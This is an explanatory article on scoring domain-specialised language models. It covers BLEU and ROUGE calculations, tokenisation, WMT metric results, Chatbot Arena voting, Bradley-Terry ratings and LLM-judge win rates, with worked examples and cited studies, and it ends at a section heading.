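# BLEU scores and arena win rates as measures of domain-specialised language models

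## Domain-specialised models and how they are scored

A domain-specialised language model is a general-purpose language model that developers have trained further on material from one field, such as medicine, law or space engineering, to make it better in that field. To show that the extra training worked, developers often report a BLEU score, which counts the words and phrases that the model's answers share with stored answers, and a win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model wins against another model.

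Linghu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both BLEU scores and a win rate in *Cognitively Layered Data Synthesis for Domain Adaptation of LLMs*. They trained a small open model on roughly 230,000 questions and answers about tracking satellites and space debris, mixed with 600,000 general examples, and tested the resulting model, SSA-LLM-8B, on 1,644 new questions. Its score on BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts single words, was 52.08 out of 100, up from 21.33 before the training. Another language model, acting as judge, compared its answers with the original model's and gave it a win rate of 82.21%. Linghu and colleagues conclude from the BLEU gain that their data put substantial domain knowledge into the model. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the two scores measure.

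### Fine-tuning

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, piece of a word) and picking from the likely ones. Its general ability comes from pre-training on an enormous, mixed body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, here questions from the field and their answers. For each of thousands of examples, the training program feeds in the question, computes the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the stored answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those words slightly more probable. Before fine-tuning, some developers train the model on raw text from the field, which is called continual pre-training.

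This procedure does not separate content from phrasing. A model trained on a cardiologist's answers learns what the cardiologist knows about heart rhythms and also that the answers run to three sentences and open with a definition, because learning either one raises the probability the model assigns to the words in those answers.

Expert time is expensive, so another language model often writes a specialised model's training answers. Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, used a large Llama model to turn the literature on electrocardiography (the recording of the heart's electrical activity) into question-and-answer pairs, then fine-tuned two other Llama models on them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 doctor-patient conversations generated by ChatGPT. In both cases, the test answers were produced by the same process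 as the training answers but held out of training. The fine-tuned models had therefore been trained on the style of the test answers, unlike the general-purpose models they were compared with.

### Marking open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark because a program only has to compare a letter with the answer key. But Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, found that reordering the options in a popular multiple-choice test changed which models scored highest. The bigger limitation for a specialised model is that its users ask questions without supplying four options, and get a paragraph in reply.

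A paragraph has no answer key. Two cardiologists who explain the same trace will write different things and can both be right. An answer can also be right for four sentences and dangerous in the fifth, and it isn't obvious what mark that deserves. Developers need some stand-in for the key, and the usual ones rest on four terms:

- A reference answer is the answer stored with a test question, against which a program or a judge compares the model's answer.
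- A baseline model is the model that the new one has to beat, typically the same model before the extra training.
- BLEU is a score for the share of an answer's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference, lowered when the answer is shorter than the reference.
- A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins, with ties usually counted as half.

Scoring against a reference assumes that the more similar an answer is to the reference, the better it is, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, their survey of automatic scores. This assumption is plausible when there are few good ways to say something, and becomes less so as the number grows.

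Win rates avoid the assumption but depend on the baseline. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of medical models in German, the opponent is typically the unadapted source model, and a judge model records a win, a loss or a tie. This is a fair test of whether the training helped, but it doesn't show how the model compares with anything else a hospital might use. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) includes a comparison with a stronger opponent. Its medical model, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), consistently beat the untuned version. Against a general model with 24 billion parameters, the untuned version had a win rate of 0.09 and the medical model 0.31. The paper accurately describes this as a 3.5-fold increase, but the medical model still won fewer than a third of its comparisons with the larger model.

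### Correlation, and the two levels of agreement

Researchers trust an automatic score, or metric, when it tends to rise and fall with the judgement of experts in the field. They measure this with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the metric's scores and the experts' scores fall along a rising straight line. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. It is the number of pairs of models that both sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

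Suppose three models each answer three questions, and an expert and a metric both score the answers. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's grade on every question | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Metric, question 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Metric, question 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Metric, question 3 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Metric, average | 25 | 20 | 18 |

The metric looks excellent on the averages. It ranks the models in the same order as the expert, so Kendall's tau is 1. Pearson's r is 0.97 rather than 1 because the metric's gap between A and B is wider than its gap between B and C, while the expert's gaps are equal.

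The metric wrongly ranks B above A on question 1 and C above B on question 2, and it reverses the whole order on question 3. It gets four of the nine pairwise comparisons right, which is worse than chance, and its average tau over the three questions is −0.11. The errors differ in direction, so averaging the scores across questions mostly cancels them out.

System-level agreement is agreement about the ranking of whole models, and item-level agreement is agreement about single answers. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines them using the same two steps in a different order. The system-level calculation averages each model's scores and then correlates the averages, while the item-level calculation correlates scores within each question and then averages the correlations.

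The gap between the levels is large in real data too. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, the task for which BLEU was invented. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, cites results for translation into English in which BLEU correlates with human ratings above 0.9 at the system level and below 0.5 on single segments. Wei also picked out extreme individual cases. A translation of a Chinese sentence about two factories closing ended "the power market demand will be greatly reduced". It scored 0.066 because the reference says much the same thing in other words, but human raters put it in their top third. Another translation left a person's name in Chinese characters, followed by the word "wrote". It scored 0.707 because the reference was only a few tokens long and the rest matched, but raters put it near the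 bottom. Wei notes that good paraphrases with scores as low as the first are quite rare, but a doctor reading a single answer cannot tell whether it is one of them.

Newer metrics still often disagree with human judgement. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of automatic scorers with human ratings across 14 language pairs. GPT-4.1, a general language model with a simple grading prompt, shared first place at ranking translation systems but came 18th at judging single passages. BLEU came sixth on both. The contest uses a different measure for each task, so only the placings can be compared between tasks, not the raw figures. *In the Blind* (2026) tested three neural translation metrics on picking the better of two translations. They matched the human preference 56–58% of the time, where guessing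 would give 50%.

A hospital choosing between two models can reasonably want system-level evidence, but anyone who means to act on one particular answer needs item-level evidence. Validating a metric at one level does not validate it at the other. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, built a test in which models complete sentences with a missing technical term, and found that results on it correlated at r = 0.99 with results on an expert-curated benchmark. This strongly supports using the test to rank models by their command of a field's terms, but not using it to decide whether to trust a given paragraph from the top-ranked model.

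Even at the system level, a single outlier can produce a high r. If experts give three decent models 6, 7 and 8, and the metric gives them 20, 23 and 20, Pearson's r is zero. Adding a broken model that gets 0 from both raises r to 0.97, although the metric is no better at telling the decent models apart. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) raises the same problem with outliers in general and adds that they often exist. Partly for this reason, translation researchers moved to pairwise accuracy, the fraction of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as humans do, and later to a version that accounts for how statistically certain each difference is. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) traces this change.

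Overlap scores agree least with human judgement when models are similar in quality, which is when agreement matters most. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested ROUGE, a family of overlap scores that also count how much of the reference an answer covers. They kept only pairs of summarisation systems separated by the small differences that papers commonly report. For those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was near zero.

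### Three ways a score can mislead

A score can rank models in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but exaggerate the gap between them. It can also be accurate about what it measures while readers take it as proof of something else, such as factual correctness. These problems are worth distinguishing because fixing one often does nothing for the others.

In the cardiology study by Ahrens and colleagues, BLEU seems to have ranked the models in the wrong order. The study tested three versions each of two Llama models (plain, fine-tuned, and with a search tool that supplied relevant passages) and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a general-purpose commercial model. Claude came sixth on BLEU but tied for first when a cardiologist graded the answers, while the smaller fine-tuned Llama came second on BLEU but tied for last in the cardiologist's grading. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven set-ups, the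 two rankings agree on three and disagree on thirteen, and the cardiologist's ranking has ties in the other five. This gives a Kendall's tau of about −0.48.

That number is striking, but it comes from one cardiologist and 50 questions, 40 of which were deliberately more complex than the training material. BLEU was calculated on held-back questions from the same source as the training data, so some of the reversal is probably due to the change of questions rather than to BLEU.

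Fine-tuning raised the BLEU score of Sun and colleagues' medical model by 549%, a figure that exaggerates the improvement. The score rose from 0.0033 to 0.0216 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost any improvement looks huge as a percentage when it starts that close to zero. On the same answers, the single-word version of ROUGE rose by 22%. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade 20 answers from each model for accuracy, comprehensiveness, helpfulness and relevance. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse on all four, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The model may well have improved a little, since 20 answers are too few to rule that out, but the grades give no evidence of a sixfold improvement.

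Win rates can also exaggerate a model's advantage, but for a different reason. They record how often one answer beats another but not by how much, so a model whose answers were all only slightly better would win every comparison.

Misreading is harder to catch, because the score itself is correct. If a reference answer has twenty words and one of them is the dose of a drug, a model that copies the other nineteen and gets the dose wrong still matches 95% of the words, but the error could kill a patient. Ahrens and colleagues are about right that overlap scores can show that a model has taken on the style of the reference answers, but cannot confirm that it knows more. Their fine-tuned models probably did know more, but the evidence is a set of multiple-choice questions that an expert had checked, on which the smaller model went from 73.0% to 84.3%. A larger BLEU gain would not have strengthened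 that evidence. Correcting a misreading takes a separate test of the property the reader cares about, not more test questions.

People who build and evaluate these models hold three main positions on how to score them. Some would keep comparing answers with a reference, because the comparison is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it ties the score to content fixed in advance. Others would ask a person or a model which of two answers is better, because a good answer can take many forms and choosing between two is easier than scoring one on its own. The rest want experts in the field to grade each answer against written criteria, because an answer can share the reference's wording or be generally preferred and still be wrong.

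## The case for comparing answers with a reference text

In the early 2000s, developers of translation software depended mostly on human raters to judge whether a change had helped. The ratings took weeks or months, and nobody could reuse them for the next version. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", as a substitute for skilled judges when developers needed quick, frequent checks to sort good ideas from bad ones day by day.

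The case for the method is that the person who wrote the reference has already decided what a good answer contains. A program can then compare any number of new answers with the reference with very little extra work.

### Calculating BLEU and ROUGE

The program first splits the answer and the reference into tokens, which are roughly words and punctuation marks. It then takes four steps.

1. It counts the answer's single words, and its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit that researchers call clipping. Papineni and colleagues' example was a machine that translates a sentence as "the" seven times over. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven words occur in it, but only two earn credit.
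2. It divides each count by the total number of n-grams of that length in the answer. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. In the example, p₁ is 2/7.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the precisions by multiplying the four together and taking the fourth root. A zero in any of them makes the whole score zero.
4. It lowers the score of answers that are too short, since a model could otherwise get high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. If the answer has c tokens and the reference has r, and c is smaller than r, the program multiplies the score by exp(1 − r/c). This factor is the brevity penalty (BP). For longer answers it is 1.

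The full formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though most papers multiply it by 100. This standard version is called BLEU-4. BLEU-1, which Linghu and colleagues reported for their satellite-tracking model, uses p₁ alone.

To score a whole test set, the program adds up the matches, totals and lengths over all sentences before dividing. A sentence with no four-word match therefore lowers the score a little instead of contributing a zero. When a sentence has several references, a match with any of them counts, and the program takes the reference length r from the one closest in length to the answer.

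Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 for judging summaries, where leaving out an important point is a serious fault. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, with the same clipping, and divides the count in two ways:

Precision = matching words ÷ words in the answer

Recall = matching words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. ROUGE needs no brevity penalty because an answer that leaves things out has low recall. Other versions of ROUGE count longer runs of words, and the best choice seems to depend on the data. Oliva and colleagues report that Rankel's team found ROUGE-1 the weakest version and ROUGE-4 the strongest on news summaries, while Peyrard's team found that ROUGE-1 agreed best with human judgement on other data.

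### A worked example

Suppose the reference answer is "give 5 mg of the drug twice a day with food". The table scores four invented answers against it, splitting the text at spaces.

| Answer | Precisions for runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| give 50 mg of the drug twice a day with food | 10/11, 8/10, 7/9, 6/8 | 1 | 81 | 91 |
| the patient should take 5 mg at breakfast and 5 mg at dinner | 3/13, 1/12, 0/11, 0/10 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
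| give 5 mg of the drug | 6/6, 5/5, 4/4, 3/3 | 0.43 | 43 | 71 |
| give 5mg of the drug twice a day with food | 9/10, 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 | 0.90 | 71 | 86 |

The first answer is a tenfold overdose, but it gets the highest score in the table because only one word is wrong and most of its word runs still match the reference. The second answer is a good instruction, but it shares only "the", "5" and "mg" with the reference. It contains "5 mg" twice and gets credit for it once. Its BLEU-4 score is zero because it shares no three-word run with the reference.

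Every word of the third answer matches the reference, but it omits how often the patient should take the drug. The brevity penalty works as intended and cuts the score from 100 to 43. The fourth answer is correct, but a missing space lowers its score by 29 points.

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for several references, so its defenders would be partly right to object to testing it with only one. Extra references raise the scores of good answers that use different words. If a second expert had written "take 5 mg at breakfast and 5 mg at dinner", the paraphrase would score 75 instead of 0. But the overdose would still score 81, because extra references do not lower the score of a wrong answer that uses the right words.

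The objection also holds that BLEU is meant to score whole test sets, so its errors in scoring single sentences should average out. As Papineni and colleagues put it, "quantity leads to quality". Averaging works when the errors affect all models alike. But a model that regularly garbles numbers loses only a few points on each question, and a longer test will not increase that loss.

### BLEU's original validation

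Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on about 500 sentences from Chinese news stories. They compared five sets of English translations, three by commercial programs and two by people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers then rated the translations of a random sample of the sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers, who saw only the translations, and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

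Five points is a small sample for a correlation, and the two human translators scored far above the three programs on BLEU. Such a gap raises Pearson's r for the same reason that a single broken model does. Still, BLEU also put the programs in the right order, including two that the raters thought were close, which was an impressive start for a method that costs nothing to run.

In the same paper, the better human translator scored 0.35 against four references but 0.26 against two. A specialised model's BLEU score therefore has meaning only in relation to its test set, and no fixed score counts as good. Papineni and colleagues also found that the five systems ranked in the same order when each story had only one reference, chosen at random from the four. They concluded that one reference per sentence is enough on a large test, provided the references don't all come from the same translator.

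Tests of specialised models often break that condition because a single language model wrote all the reference answers, as in Sun and colleagues' medical study. The fine-tuned model has also been trained on text in that model's style, whereas none of the five systems in the original experiment had trained on text by the people who wrote the references. Papineni and colleagues suggested that BLEU could be adapted to summarisation and similar tasks, but did not test it on them.

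### Why developers still use overlap scores

The plainest reason to compare answers with a reference text is speed. A laptop can compute BLEU for thousands of answers in seconds, while human ratings are slow even for well-organised teams. Lavie and colleagues, who ran the 2025 contest for automatic translation scorers, had two sets of human ratings for most languages, but the second set arrived too late for a full analysis. The raters had also seen only half of the texts. The organisers chose the texts that the competing systems had translated most differently, and they measured the differences with chrF, an overlap score that works like BLEU but counts runs of characters instead of words.

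BLEU also gives the same score every time for the same answers and references, which neither people nor most judge models do. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of their scores for the same translation averaged 15.6 points. For Tencent's automatic judge, run ten times on each translation, it averaged 3.3 points. For BLEU it would be zero. A repeatable score can still be wrong, but when BLEU changes, a developer at least knows that the change came from the answers rather than from inconsistent scoring.

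Defenders also argue that BLEU is unbiased, but this argument is weaker than the first two because BLEU gives higher scores to answers worded like the reference. Anyone can, however, read the reference to see which wording is rewarded. Defenders contrast BLEU with a language model acting as judge, which may favour long answers or writing that resembles its own. Oliva and colleagues note that such a judge's scores can also shift when someone rewords the prompt.

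BLEU is also a simple formula with no training data, so it avoids the risk neural metrics face when they score text unlike the text they were trained on. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) tested three general-purpose models on two West African languages. In Fongbe, human raters gave Gemini 2.20 and the other two models 1.03 and 1.05. BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural network's representation of their words, gave all three between 0.832 and 0.884. BLEU clearly separated Gemini from the others, with 7.2 against 5.0 and 1.9. In Hausa, though, BLEU ranked Claude first while the raters preferred GPT-4o, and with three models per language neither result proves much. The concern about training data also applies to specialised fields, whose vocabulary may be rare in the text used to train a neural metric.

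Another weakness of trained scorers is that developers can tune their systems to score well on them. In the 2025 contest, COMET-22, a neural network trained on past human ratings, matched human rankings of systems less closely than BLEU did, scoring 0.709 to BLEU's 0.770. When Lavie and colleagues reran the comparison on a selection of systems to allow for those that had been tuning to automatic metrics, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU hardly changed. This may be because few translation teams still tune to BLEU. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on answers from the same source as the test references is in effect tuning to BLEU.

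I think the best use of BLEU for a specialised model is as an alarm during development.

If a developer saves a copy of the model every few hours and BLEU falls from 40 to 5 between two copies, the model has probably developed a fault rather than started to paraphrase more. It may be answering in the wrong language, repeating itself or stopping after a few words, and the developer can find out which by reading ten answers. Comparing a model with its own recent copy also removes much of the difference in style that distorts comparisons between unrelated models. However, the developer can conclude very little from a rise from 40 to 41.

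Overlap scores also suit tasks with fixed wording. Oliva and colleagues recommend them for short outputs and for text that must closely match the reference. That description covers diagnosis codes, part numbers and legally required warnings, but not explanations of heart traces.

### Tokenisation and SacreBLEU

For years, BLEU scores were hard to compare across papers because research groups split their text into tokens in different ways. Adding a comma to the correct answer from the worked example gives "give 5 mg of the drug twice a day, with food". If the program splits only at spaces, "day," is a different token from "day", and the answer scores 74. If the program makes the comma a separate token, "day" matches again and the score is 77.

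*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Matt Post, 2018) found that scores differed by up to 1.8 points between commonly used settings. Translation papers have often treated half a point as a real improvement, so a group could appear to beat a rival just by splitting words differently.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that takes the model's untokenised output and applies a standard tokeniser to both the output and the reference. It also prints its settings in a line that authors can paste into their papers. The line that Lavie and colleagues give for the 2025 contest lists one reference per text, case-sensitive matching, the standard tokeniser, the smoothing method and the program version. They used separate tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and also reported spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text in every language into word pieces with one shared tokeniser.

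Smoothing replaces zero precisions with small positive numbers, so that having no matches at one run length doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. With SacreBLEU's default smoothing, the breakfast-and-dinner paraphrase scores about 7 instead of 0. The choice between BLEU-1 and BLEU-4 matters far more. On BLEU-1, the paraphrase scores 23 and the overdose answer scores 91. If a paper on a specialised model reports a BLEU score without these settings, readers can't safely compare it with scores from other papers.

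A standard tokeniser makes scores consistent, but a wrong answer can still outscore a correct one. SacreBLEU's usual tokeniser leaves "5mg" as a single token, so the correct answer without the space still scores ten points below the overdose. The default version of chrF ignores spaces, so that answer would get full marks, but the overdose would still score about 91 because only one character is wrong.

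### Current practice in machine translation

Translation researchers have compared automatic scores with human ratings for longer than anyone else, mainly through the contests at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The table shows how well four kinds of scorer agreed with human ratings in the last two years. The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from that year's findings, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3*. Both contests measured agreement on system rankings with soft pairwise accuracy, which takes statistical certainty into account and has a maximum of 1. The languages changed between the years, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

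| Scorer | Ranking systems, 2025 | Ranking systems, 2026 | Scoring single passages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| spBLEU | 0.784 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| Leading judge model (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

Overlap scores do better here than their reputation suggests. They beat COMET-22 at ranking systems in both 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 they came within 0.04 of the leading judge model. The 2025 result surprised the organisers, who suspected that their unusually hard texts, longer passages and wider range of languages partly explained it. On single passages in 2026, however, the judge model was far ahead.

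Researchers do not treat any of these scores as conclusive. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics to give contestants early results, and warned that the ranking might favour systems that choose among several drafts using such metrics. The official ranking, based on human evaluation, was to replace it. For day-to-day work, teams increasingly use judge models. Tencent's team reports general translation quality with two scores from judge models and no overlap score.

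Judge models are also losing some of their disadvantages. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists the 2026 contest's findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". A small open model is cheap to run, and researchers can keep a fixed copy of it, so much of the complaint that judges are expensive and change without notice doesn't apply to it.

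Reference texts have kept their value better than counting shared words has. Both judge-model scores that Tencent's team uses for general translation compare the output with a reference. In the 2025 contest, one team entered two versions of a judge built on OpenAI's o3 model. The version with access to references scored 0.549 on single passages, and the version without them scored 0.499.

References should matter even more for specialised models. A judge of translation always has the source text, which contains everything the translation should convey. A question about a drug's dose does not contain the dose, so a judge without a reference must already know it.

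## The case for asking which of two answers is better

A judge can also read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, without a reference. This became the best-known way to rank chatbots after a group of researchers, most of them at Berkeley, opened a free voting website called Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena (Arena, 2026).

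Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that for many complex tasks a single correct answer is hard to establish and sometimes doesn't exist. Someone choosing between two explanations of a heart murmur doesn't need a single correct answer. The instruction to take 5 mg at breakfast and 5 mg at dinner scored zero on BLEU-4, but voters might well prefer it to the reference.

Choosing is also easier than scoring, because scores are only comparable if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Tencent's professional annotators used it differently, and their scores for the same translation varied widely. If one annotator marks everything 15 points lower than another, they disagree about every score but can still agree about which of two answers is better. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they could not hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading scheme.

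Their other argument concerns memorisation. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published tests and their answers, so a model may score well only because it has seen the questions. Arena has no set list of questions that a model could memorise in advance, because users type whatever they want to know. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, they found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. However, nobody can run exactly the same Arena test twice, and repeatability is one of the main attractions of BLEU.

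### One vote, from prompt to reveal

Suppose a pharmacist asks Arena whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can also take ibuprofen. The site sends the question to two models and shows their answers side by side, without naming the models. The pharmacist can ask both models follow-up questions until one seems better, though the average conversation in the early data had only 1.3 turns. As Chiang and colleagues describe the procedure, the pharmacist then votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

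Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes don't count towards the ranking if the user knows which models are competing. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned a model or its developer by name, since models sometimes reveal their identity. Some of the hidden models have codenames because their developers are testing them before release, a practice that has led to a dispute about the leaderboard's fairness.

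The site more often draws pairs whose result is still uncertain, so that fewer votes go to pairs whose result is already clear. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800.

### Turning votes into ratings

A model's raw win rate depends on which opponents it has faced. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for this. It gives every competitor a rating R and assumes that the chance that i beats j is:

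P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

When the ratings are equal, the chance that i wins is one half. When i is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and the chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. With a 400-point lead, i is expected to win ten times for every loss, a 91% chance.

To fit the ratings, a program starts by giving every model the same rating. For each vote, it uses the formula to compute the probability of the voter's choice. It then adjusts the ratings until the votes as a whole are as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood.

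Suppose model A wins 64 of its 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 64 of its 100 with C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It also predicts A would beat C 76% of the time, although the two were never compared.

Now suppose A and C do meet 100 times, and A wins only 60. No three ratings can match all these results. The best fit puts neighbouring models 57 points apart, which predicts 58 wins for A over B and 66 for A over C. The first prediction is six wins too low and the second is six too high, so A's predicted total of 124 wins is correct.

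Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game because players improve and decline. A given version of a language model normally stays the same, so it makes more sense to calculate ratings from all the votes at once. Developers can do the same with their own votes using *Arena-Rank*, a free program from LMArena.

Each rating has a margin of error. In the 2024 method, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose range of plausible ratings lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping ranges could therefore share a rank.

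The leading models are now very close. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, seven more than the model in second place. By the formula, it should win 51% of its comparisons with that model and 55% with the model in fifteenth place, which had 1,493 points. Granite 4.1 8B, an open model about the size of the satellite-tracking model SSA-LLM-8B, had 1,305 points and should still win about 22% of its comparisons with the leader. Arena can also correct its ratings for the style of the answers, so the raw votes may split a little differently.

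A single rating also hides how much one model's advantage over another varies by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of almost 600 points and 23 points.

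This is a particular problem for specialised models, because their developers have made them better at one kind of question and a rating from general chat would mostly reflect their performance on everything else.

### Replacing the voters with a judge model

Few developers of a specialised model can collect enough votes for a ranking. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from an even match takes at least 400 votes. When Chiang and colleagues had people check the facts in both answers, each comparison took three to five minutes. At that rate, 400 comparisons would take an expert 20 to 33 hours, and the developer would have to repeat the comparisons for the next version of the model.

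Most developers therefore use an LLM judge, and they save more work by comparing the new model with a single baseline instead of many opponents. The method grew out of three tests of general-purpose chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 graded or compared answers to 80 two-part questions. AlpacaEval, from the same year, compared each model with one fixed opponent and reported how often the model won. Arena-Hard did the same with 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

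*Arena Hard*, a page on the benchmark-results site LLM Stats, reports a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's results and human preference rankings. This figure measures agreement about whole systems, not about individual pairs of answers.

All three tests lack Arena's fresh prompts as well as its voters. Their questions are fixed and public, so they can leak into training data, as with any published test.

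*LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a test of models in Lao, is a careful example of the method. It gave 500 open-ended prompts to each model and to the baseline, GPT-5-High. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, compared the answers for correctness, completeness, reasoning, clarity and fluency. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order swapped to offset position bias. The win rate was the average over all prompts and both judges.

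Gao and colleagues estimated the margin of error by repeatedly drawing a random set of prompts from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculating the win rate each time. They also reported each judge's results separately, which was useful because Qwen3-Max tended to give models from its own family higher win rates than Gemini did. The same benchmark uses BLEU for translation, where experts had written references.

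### Why a win rate against one baseline is not a rating

Gao and colleagues list their fixed baseline as a limitation of the test because it may affect the scores. The 7-billion-parameter medical model described earlier shows how large the effect can be. When its win rates against the larger general model are converted to points with the Bradley-Terry formula, it moves from 402 points below that model to 139 points below, a gain of 263 points. The table shows how the same gain would look against other baselines. Only the first row contains real results, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

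| Baseline | Win rate before training | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| The general model with 24 billion parameters | 9% | 31% |
| The same medical model before training | 50% | 82% |
| A model 402 points weaker than that | 91% | 98% |

The same training more than triples the win rate or barely changes it, depending on the baseline. Developers usually report the comparison in the second row. A model can win 82% of those comparisons and still lose more than two thirds of its comparisons with a larger general model.

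Two specialised models with the same win rate against the same baseline can differ in quality. Suppose both beat the baseline on the same 60 questions out of 100 and lose on the other 40. Each has a win rate of 60%, but one could have answered all 100 questions better than the other. An arena would reveal this because it also compares the two models directly.

Neither number gives an absolute level of quality. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change its predictions. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, a model's score reflects its results against the other models in the pool. If two models both recommend a dangerous dose, the one that explains it more clearly can win the vote. Arena users can press "both are bad", but a judge model limited to recording a win, a loss or a tie cannot report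 that both answers are bad.

### The founders' evidence on agreement

The founders of Arena defended the method with figures on how often different judges agreed. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models involved are long out of date.

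Chiang and colleagues then tested Arena's voters. They randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students, whom the paper calls experts, checked the facts with a search engine. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
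| Voters agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agree with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 agrees with expert 1 | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 agrees with expert 2 | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, according to voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, according to expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, according to expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

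Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the disagreement between the experts to prompts without a single right answer, and most of the remaining gap to voters who missed factual errors.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the battles were so one-sided. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82% to 89% of them. Unless those figures include many ties, someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts more often than the voters did in all four comparisons.

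The voters identified the better model, though they gave it a win rate 6 to 13 percentage points lower than the experts did. This is reasonable evidence that votes can separate a strong model from a weak one, but little evidence of whether they can separate models as close as those in first and fifteenth place on the current leaderboard.

### Arena in late 2026

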